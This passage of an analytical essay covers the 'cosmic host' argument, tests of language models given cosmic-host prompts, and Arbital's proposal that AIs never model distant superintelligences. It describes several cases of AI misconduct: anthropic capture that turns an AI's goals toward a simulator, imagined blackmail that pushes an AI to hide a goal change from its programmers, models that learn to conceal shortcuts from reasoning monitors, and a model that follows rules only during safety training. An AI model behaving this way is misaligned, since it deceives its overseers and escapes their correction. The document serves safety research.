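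But this depends on who belongs to the host. Suppose failures of alignment nearly always produce AIs with the same goal, and the host consists mainly of such AIs. It might then prefer that we fail too, because our failure would add another AI that shared its goal. Bostrom raises this possibility himself. The host's preference could therefore go either way, even on a question as basic as whether people should align an AI with their own values.

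His advice on timing is tentative for similar reasons. He thinks the host would dislike delays that raised the chance of nobody ever building superintelligence. A leading developer that paused for six months to check its safety measures would pose little risk of this, because competitors would catch up. A global six-month ban might pose more, since public opposition could grow and so could the agencies enforcing the ban. But he finds it very unclear whether a later superintelligence's character would suit the host better or worse, and that could matter just as much.

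Bostrom gives three possible moral reasons to defer to the cosmic host: cosmic norms might be part of what morality is, our ordinary duties to cooperate might extend to the host, or the host might know more than we do about moral truths. He illustrates the duty to cooperate with a sleeping compartment on a train where all the other passengers have asked to keep the window open. A passenger strong enough to close it anyway may still have a moral reason not to.

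In that example, though, the passengers have said what they want. A guest can also ask about the rules of the house, and an immigrant can look up the law, but nobody has told us anything about the host's wishes. Bostrom accepts that, without a message, our own moral thinking may be our only evidence of the host's moral views. He suggests imagining how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or to beings that evolved differently. This is good advice, but people can follow it without believing that a host exists.

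### Cooperating with minds one never meets

If members of the host can meet, they could develop norms much as countries do. Those that can't meet need another way to arrive at norms. Bostrom suggests that advanced societies might come to share values as they develop, especially once they all have AI advisers and can redesign themselves. They might also model one another's choices and adjust their own to fit.

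A related proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), needs less modelling. Agents treat their own choices as evidence about what others choose, so they can cooperate with those who probably reason as they do without studying any one of them in detail.

Newcomb's problem is the standard illustration. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If you treat your choice as evidence of the prediction, the expected value is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both. A causal reasoner argues that the choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so taking both always yields $1,000 more. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

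ECL applies the evidential reasoning to distant civilisations. Suppose ours could give up something worth c to us in order to do something that another civilisation values, and it has the same choice about us. Neither will ever find out what the other did. Helping is worthwhile, on the evidential view, if

d × b > c

where b is what the other's help is worth to us, and d is how much likelier that help is given that we help than given that we don't. If b is 5 and c is 1, d has to exceed 20 percentage points. Two exact copies would easily meet this condition. Two civilisations with unrelated ways of thinking would not, because d would be zero.

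A large world can make up for a weak connection. Suppose a thousand civilisations face the same choice, and each one's help would be worth 5 to us. Even if d is only 0.1 percentage points for each, the expected benefit is 1,000 × 0.001 × 5 = 5, which is more than the 1 we give up by helping. This works only if one act of help can benefit many civilisations at once, as protecting some kind of life might if they all cared about it. If each civilisation had to divide its help among the thousand others, the benefit to us would fall to about 0.005, far less than we give up.

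If enough civilisations reasoned this way, each would give some weight to the others' goals, which would look like a norm that nobody had negotiated. ECL differs from trade because no one makes an offer or checks that anyone keeps a promise. It also doesn't require predicting any particular mind. But the agents need some idea of how many others reason as they do and what those others tend to value, and people have no observations to base either estimate on.

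### Five assumptions

The author of *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 project that tests how language models respond to such ideas, also published a critique of Bostrom's argument in March 2026. The author lists five assumptions that the argument needs, each building on the ones before it:

- Rationality is a useful starting point for thinking about superintelligences and alien minds.
- At least some advanced civilisations can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps without contact.
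- They have stable preferences about what happens across the universe.
- Some of these preferences bind us morally, or it would be prudent for us to follow them.
- A superintelligence could discover what they are.

If each of the five had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Carlsmith's warning about arguments with many steps applies here too, and nobody has good grounds for any of these numbers, so it's more useful to ask where the argument is most likely to fail.

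The assumption of rationality is less doubtful than some others, because the cosmic host requires only some minds that plan, and a civilisation that controls a galaxy presumably plans in some sense. Other alien minds might suit their surroundings perfectly without ever reasoning about policies or cooperation. Octopuses, for example, are intelligent but have not developed advanced technology.

Coordination is much harder to defend. Two civilisations a million light years apart would wait two million years for a reply, and neither could easily check what the other was doing deep inside its territory. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) avoids the need for messages, but it only works if civilisations with quite different histories reason in similar ways.

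Even civilisations that could coordinate might not care to. They might hide from possible enemies, leave others alone on principle, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. If most of them behave like this, the host is a minority with strong preferences, and its wishes have less claim on everyone else. Its power could still make it prudent to obey. But the March 2026 critique distinguishes a norm, which persists because many parties expect one another to comply, from domination, where one party is strong enough to impose a rule with almost no effort. Domination gives people much less of a moral reason to defer than a norm does.

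The assumption that the host's norms can be discovered seems the weakest. A superintelligence might reason well about what alien civilisations would want and still need observations to find out whether any exist. Its designers couldn't check its answer. If nobody can discover the norms, they can guide design only in a general way, towards AI that is cooperative, lawful and modest in its wants. People already have reasons to want such an AI that don't involve the host. The host would change their plans only where its wishes differed from their own, which is where they know least about it.

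### What this means for someone who only forecasts AI

Forecasting AI doesn't require any of the five assumptions. METR's trend, the race in *AI 2027* and most of Carlsmith's premises would be the same whether or not a civilisation in another galaxy had norms. Forecasters also have no reason to move a date earlier or later because a simulator could in principle interfere, since nothing anyone has observed indicates when or how it would.

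Forecasting how AIs will behave may still require considering what they believe about a cosmic host. An AI that took the idea seriously might act on it even if no host existed, just as anthropic capture could influence an AI that no one was simulating. The forecaster would then need to predict the behavior of an AI on Earth, which researchers can ask directly about the host.

### Thirty scenarios and a prompt

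*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* describes such a test. The test began with a 37-clause set of principles modelled on an early version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Language models playing six delegates then proposed changes to each clause. Five delegates represented ethical traditions, including Kant's ethics, virtue ethics and the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. A further step combined the 222 proposed changes into a single document. One version of the document expressed 10% confidence in a cosmic host, and another expressed 90%.

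The author gave models these documents as prompts and asked them to respond to 30 invented dilemmas, drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. Each offered a choice between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. The author designed the dilemmas so that ordinary alignment and concern for a host would favour different answers. Most models answered the full set three times with each prompt and three times without one.

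| Model | Chose the cosmic option without a prompt | Change with the 90% prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | up 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | up 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | up 3 points |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 | between 0% and 11% | down for GPT-5.1, little change for GPT-5.4 |

Without a prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare about 73% of the time and Opus 4.6 53%. The GPT models mostly chose to reduce suffering. Nearly all the models also tended to rank the cosmic option last. Gemini 3 Pro was more divided. It ranked that option last in 66% of its answers without a prompt and 53% with the 90% version, but seldom placed it in the middle.

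Three runs of 30 dilemmas produce only 90 answers. Gemini 3 Pro's 17-point rise amounts to about 15 answers, or about five dilemmas if it usually gave the same answer in all three runs. Opus 4.6's rise amounts to three answers. The gap between Gemini and the others is probably real, but the differences among the others could easily be chance.

Besides urging cooperation with a host, the 90% prompt gave strict priority to preventing severe suffering. In a dilemma called "Empathy Engine", cosmic cooperation meant keeping a machine running in which trillions of simulated beings suffered. Several models, including GPT-5.1, chose the cosmic option without the prompt but rejected it with the prompt. Across the whole set of dilemmas, Opus 4.5 shifted 15 points towards reducing suffering, nearly four times as much as it shifted towards the cosmic option. A model with a low figure in the table may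 therefore have been following the prompt's instruction to prevent suffering.

### Reasoning or pattern-matching?

A model might pick the cosmic option because it followed the argument for cooperating with distant minds, or because the prompt's many references to aliens cued an answer about them. To separate these explanations, the author wrote another prompt that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare and kept only the decision theory, such as choosing the policy one would want similar agents everywhere to adopt.

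Gemini 3 Pro then chose the cosmic option even more often, 25 points above its starting level. Opus 4.6 moved only slightly further than it had with the 90% prompt. This is some evidence that Gemini responded to the structure of the argument. But the new prompt also dropped the priority on suffering, which had been making cosmic answers less frequent, so this change may explain part of the extra rise.

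The author also gave the models 81 questions about problems like Newcomb's that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. With the 90% prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's answers shifted 29 points towards evidential reasoning, Opus 4.5's shifted 12 and GPT-5.1's shifted 6. Opus 4.5 hardly moved towards the cosmic option in the dilemmas, so its answers may reflect some of the decision theory but not the conclusions a believer in the host would draw from it.

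Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept the machine in "Empathy Engine" running when it answered at once, but the version that reasons before answering rejected it. That version argued that civilisations willing to tolerate such suffering would destroy the basis for cooperating with one another. Its answer reads like someone working through the argument, though a model can produce a good justification for a choice it made on other grounds.

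A better control would be a prompt of the same length and style whose decision theory made no sense. If Gemini's answers shifted just as far with that prompt, the author's main finding would be in doubt. Models may also be pattern-matching on the dilemmas, since language models wrote them from the kind of fiction that other models were trained on.

### What the models discussed among themselves

An AI that considers a cosmic host only when a document tells it to is less of a concern for a forecaster than one that raises the subject itself. The author therefore had Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hold panel discussions. Without a prompt about a host, the models talked for 24 turns and never brought up simulators or acausal cooperation. The later turns were mostly about governance.

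However, a moderator guided the panel's conversation with four questions, while the panels with prompts got five. The models didn't mention simulators, but this shows only that those four questions didn't lead them to the subject, not that they never think about such things. Because the questions were not the same for every panel, the prompt may not explain the whole difference between the discussions.

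A 60-turn conversation with no moderator is more informative. All three models began with the 90% prompt. They discussed simulations and cosmic decision theory for about the first 15 turns, and from about turn 20 they mostly discussed governance, with some decision theory. Gemini took the prompt most seriously and argued both that it was too dangerous to use and that the universe would be an "amoral shell" without it. The other two kept returning to institutions and coalitions.

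The author traced these themes by counting 10 to 16 keywords for each of seven topics and scaling each topic's counts to its own peak. The scaled counts show when talk of simulations rose and fell, but they can't show that the models discussed governance more than anything else. Checking that requires reading the transcripts. A single conversation also can't show whether the same drift would happen again.

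Some of Gemini's apparent openness to cosmic norms may just be unreliability with long, strange prompts. In two panels with the 10% prompt, it claimed that the document expressed close to 90% confidence, even after the other models quoted the actual wording. In one panel it maintained this over ten turns and said the others were hallucinating "a more comfortable document". In the other it corrected itself after about 15 turns. Yet in the dilemmas, the same prompt made Gemini choose the cosmic option 15 points less often, which is consistent with a correct reading.

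Claude was at the other extreme. In a separate 40-turn conversation between two copies of Opus 4.1, the author told one copy to be slightly more sympathetic to the host. That copy had essentially conceded by turn 24. Safety training might explain this, or the case for the host might be hard to defend for that long.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and its immediate successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the cosmic option less often both with and without the 90% prompt. But the prompt that contained only decision theory moved its answers 26 points towards cosmic norms, about as far as it moved the older model's. The author changed only the models' prompts. Training a model on such a document might have a much larger effect, or a different one.

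## A proposal for an AI that never thinks about distant superintelligences

Most of the models in the cosmic host test discussed distant minds because a prompt told them to. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* proposes designing powerful AIs so that they never think about such minds. A later critique credits the idea to Yudkowsky, who also defended it in the page's comments. The page has no date, but Yudkowsky and others last updated its companion, *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, in March 2016, when no AI could have followed an argument like Bostrom's.

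The rule would cover every AI except a "Sovereign", Arbital's name for an AI that acts in the world on its own judgment instead of carrying out limited tasks. Designers could drop the rule if they were extremely confident in an AI's values and in its resistance to manipulation.

### Four feared harms

An AI that tries to predict a hostile superintelligence in detail might end up simulating something like one. Even a crude simulation might find a way to influence the AI running it. Nobody should let a hostile superintelligence near people, and Arbital applies the same rule to a simulated one.

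The AI might also come to believe that it is in a simulation, and that the simulator controls whatever causes its experiences. It might then start serving the simulator instead of its developers.

The third harm is blackmail. Arbital's example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. A local AI imagines one and concludes that the maximiser will do something terrible unless the local AI adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. As with Roko's basilisk, the victim works out the threat without anyone sending it.

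The last harm is "mindcrime". An AI that modelled an alien civilisation in enough detail might create conscious beings inside its own computations, and those beings could suffer. This could happen without any hostile mind being involved. Whether a simulated being can be conscious is an open question, so this harm is harder to assess than the others.

None of this applies to a weak system. Arbital accepts that an AI is in no danger if it can't model a dangerous mind or reason about acausal influence.

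### Changing what an AI believes about its surroundings

According to the companion page, the second harm could arise in some designs for safe AI that have the system do what its programmers mean, even if they type something different. When keystrokes arrive, the AI works out who caused them and what that person wanted. Its goal therefore depends on what it believes caused its inputs.

A distant superintelligence could exploit that belief through anthropic capture. If the superintelligence simulated many copies of AIs like ours, our AI might decide that the keystrokes it receives probably came from the simulator. It would then look for the simulator's wishes when it should look for its programmers'.

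The superintelligence never touches our AI, whose own beliefs do all the damage. Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions:

- The AI reasons about what causes its inputs, including the possibility that it is a program running somewhere else.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care what happens here, and to choose as if their decisions also settled what anyone who predicts them will expect.
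- A change in its beliefs about its surroundings can redirect its goals.

The proposed rule removes the second condition, since an AI that never considers distant superintelligences expects nothing from them.

Such an attack could be worthwhile because simulating an early AI takes few resources, and that AI's successors might one day control a large region of space. If running the copies takes a billionth of the resources the region would provide, the attack makes sense as long as it raises the chance of gaining the region by more than one in a billion. But a basic objection to Roko's basilisk applies here too. The superintelligence would rather not run the copies if our AI would expect them anyway. If our AI's expectations don't depend on whether the copies exist, the superintelligence has no reason to run any, and an AI that understood this would have no reason to expect them.

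*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 mailing list post by Rolf Nelson, who suggested that a friendly AI might protect people by using simulations to influence an unfriendly one. An AI that couldn't think about simulators would be immune to this friendly use as well.

Yudkowsky suggests another defence, aimed at the third condition. An AI instructed to "stop if your programmers want you to stop" may not stop if it has a false belief about who its programmers are. If the instruction is "stop when this input switches on", people can switch the input on whatever the AI believes about its surroundings. Yudkowsky also hopes for alarms that would sound when an AI begins to imagine distant superintelligences planning to manipulate it.

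One commenter on the companion page thought that ordinary learning would solve most of the problem. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation would make many wrong predictions, and after the hundredth it should learn to stop making them. Suppose each correction from people is half as likely in a simulation as in reality. The AI begins with odds of 99,999 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each correction halves them, so after 17 corrections it would think it was probably in the real world.

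A reply pointed out that the AI's belief might be correct. If the attack works only on an AI that can tell whether the copies exist, the superintelligence has a reason to run them. It could also give the copies the same corrections, so that their experience differs from reality only after the one decision it cares about. A correction would then be equally likely whether or not the AI was a copy, and the AI would stay 99.999% sure however many it received. This reply seems right, and it makes the directly operated switch a better defence than learning.

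### Does any task require it?

Arbital justifies the ban by claiming that no known task requires an AI short of a Sovereign to think about distant superintelligences. This is clearly true of most work, including fixing software and designing drugs. It is true even of Yudkowsky's usual task for an imagined limited superintelligence, which is to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells and put them on a plate.

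But an AI may think about things its task doesn't require. Arbital concedes that a sufficiently advanced AI would "naturally consider" distant superintelligences, for instance when thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. The ban would therefore have to stop reasoning that the AI would otherwise do on its own.

In *Epistemic exclusion* (December 2015), Yudkowsky explains that this is difficult because facts are connected, so it is hard to remove one and leave the rest. He imagines a good mathematician who must never know whether 333 is a prime number. The digits add up to 9, which shows that 9 divides the number, so the mathematician would have to avoid that trick whenever 333 came up. Someone could still ask for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), which equals 333. Similarly, an AI that had to predict everything in a house except the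 contents of the basement might build something that wasn't labeled a model of the basement but served the same purpose.

Yudkowsky adds that an imperfect exclusion may be good enough, since nobody needs an AI that both predicts everything else perfectly and knows nothing about aliens. The designers might also allow the AI only a restricted kind of model for the forbidden subject.

The claim about tasks has weakened since 2016, because companies now use AIs for safety research. An AI that reviews Bostrom's draft, or checks Arbital's proposal for mistakes, has to think about distant superintelligences at least in general terms. The training data of today's language models also includes a good deal of writing about the subject.

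### Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree

Two comments under the proposal set out the main disagreement. *distant SIs*, a copy of the page, attributes the comments to Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky.

Christiano found the idea of a simulated mind breaking out "really unconcerning". He argued that it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a far more effective way to get a powerful AI than the work people were already doing. In that case, AI work on Earth would have to be going extremely slowly, and he thought that situation would be a dead end for other reasons.

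He also expected any AI with that much computing power to be thinking about how it thinks. The important question would then be whether the AI could judge its own robustness accurately, which is a problem developers have to solve anyway. An AI that knew its own weaknesses would avoid running a hostile mind for the same reason a careful engineer avoids running a virus. Lastly, he worried that strange-sounding warnings would make AI researchers dismiss the more solid ones.

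Yudkowsky agreed that this wasn't the danger to mention first to sceptics. But he was considering an AI that has a great deal of computing power but prefers to use only a fraction of it. If that AI thought hard about hostile superintelligences, it might come to contain a smaller mind without that restraint.

Whether this answers Christiano depends on what limits the AI. If the AI is weak because it runs on little hardware, any mind it simulates has even less. If the AI is powerful but restrained, the simulated mind might gain power that the AI had chosen not to use. Christiano's point about robustness still applies to the restrained AI, but developers must solve that problem, and they might want a ban until they do.

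### Five questions for a forecaster

Arbital's rule would restrict what an AI forecaster could think about, but not what people could. A narrower rule would let the AI discuss distant superintelligences in general terms but stop it from working out in detail what a particular one would decide. The two rules give different results for some questions.

| Question | Agent to predict | Ban on the subject | Ban on detailed models |
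|---|---|---|---|
| What will the best AI score on a coding benchmark at the end of 2027? | None, if the trend continues | Allowed | Allowed |
| Will a company's next model cheat on tests more than its current one? | An AI that people can test | Allowed | Allowed |
| Will AIs take over a major government by 2030? | Future AIs on Earth | Mostly allowed | Allowed |
| Would an AI that runs a data centre behave differently if it believed it was in a simulation? | A local AI with beliefs about a simulator | Forbidden | Allowed |
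| What would a superintelligence from Earth do on meeting one from elsewhere? | A hypothetical superintelligence and a distant one | Forbidden | General answer only |

Arbital's rule allows most, but not all, of the takeover question because it also covers possible simulators, and an AI that took over could run simulations. The forecaster can ask what such an AI would do to a government without asking what it might do to copies of the forecaster. But neither rule would have made Requiem honest, because the AIs that might later control its score were on Earth. Banning thoughts about those AIs as well would make the question impossible to answer.

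Banning a forecaster from thinking about distant superintelligences would leave a important question unanswered in the data-centre case. A company about to hand over its servers would want to know whether a strange belief could change how the AI runs them. Researchers can find out by giving the AI that belief and watching what it does, much as the cosmic host test did with prompts. A forecaster that couldn't consider simulators at all couldn't plan this experiment or interpret its results, even though the experiment doesn't require anyone to simulate an alien.

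Even the last question has a useful general answer. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, discusses "values handshakes", proposed trades in which two superintelligences agree to pursue a compromise between their goals. Suppose the one from Earth has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake. Its expected share from fighting is 0.6 × 80%, or 48%, and its rival's is 32%. If both value resources in proportion to the amount, both do better with a 60–40 split. A forecaster can therefore guess, without knowing more about either mind, that they would bargain if each could check that the other kept its word.

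The same essay describes a trade without any contact, in which each side simulates the other's brain to check that the other will cooperate. Predicting how that trade would turn out requires the kind of detailed model that Arbital warns about. Nobody has to make that prediction to forecast AI over the next few decades, so a ban on it would hardly hinder forecasters.

The narrower rule prevents three of the four harms. Without a detailed model, the AI contains no hostile mind or suffering aliens, and it can't tell what a blackmailer would want. But the general idea that many simulations might exist could be enough to make an AI doubt that its programmers are real, so developers would still need a switch that works whatever the AI believes.

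They couldn't get the same protection by building a forecaster that can't model minds. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* links several of these dangers to one ability, the psychological modelling of other agents, but a forecaster needs that ability to predict cheating or a takeover.

### Could developers train the rule in?

A simple method would be to penalise an AI whenever its written reasoning mentioned distant superintelligences. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes something similar happening by accident. In a small training run that didn't feed into any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning.

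Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

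OpenAI had earlier reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a little training against a monitor of the written reasoning could make models more capable and better behaved, but that with enough pressure the models learned to hide their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi treats this as a reason never to train on the reasoning at all.

The comparison with Arbital's rule is imperfect, because a shortcut earns a model reward and a thought about aliens usually doesn't. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses when training favours breaking a rule. In a simple case, it does so if

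R₁ − q × P > R₀

where R₁ is the reward for breaking the rule, R₀ is the reward for keeping it, q is the chance that a monitor notices and P is the penalty. Suppose a forecaster earns 9 points if it avoids the forbidden subject and 10 if it doesn't, and the penalty is 10. Breaking the rule pays as long as the monitor catches fewer than one violation in ten. As the AI gets better at hiding its thoughts, q falls and the rule becomes weaker.

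If Arbital is right that no ordinary task requires such thoughts, R₁ is no higher than R₀ for ordinary work, and even a small penalty might be enough. Google's result is therefore a poor guide to an AI that writes software, but a better one to a forecaster that has to answer the data-centre question, because thinking about simulators would improve the forecaster's answer.

The rule would in one respect be harder to enforce than Google's penalty, because an unmentioned thought about a distant superintelligence might leave no sign in the AI's answer. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts because they were visible in the solutions. Developers could look for such thoughts with a monitor of the model's internal activity, like the one Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8, but if they penalised what it found, they might teach the model to evade the monitor too. Baum adds that an AI able to recognise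 safety training could learn to follow the rules only during that training.

Successful training might not last either. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI that notices a strange block in its thinking. The AI suspects that its developers put the block there to protect it, but removes it in case a distant superintelligence did so while posing as the developers. To suspect this, the AI must already be thinking about distant superintelligences, so the block has failed before the AI removes it. The author would rather make the AI's defences against such manipulation trustworthy, but admits to having no idea how.

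Developers could avoid the mysterious gap by telling the AI about the rule and the reasons for it. Companies do this when they warn staff about fraudulent emails, which staff can recognise and discuss without obeying. Mallen's proposal to train AIs to respond only to their developers' incentives fits this approach because it restricts what an AI does for a distant party but leaves it free to think about one. Developers can also test such a rule more easily than a ban on thoughts, by offering an AI a reward from an imagined simulator and checking whether its work changes.
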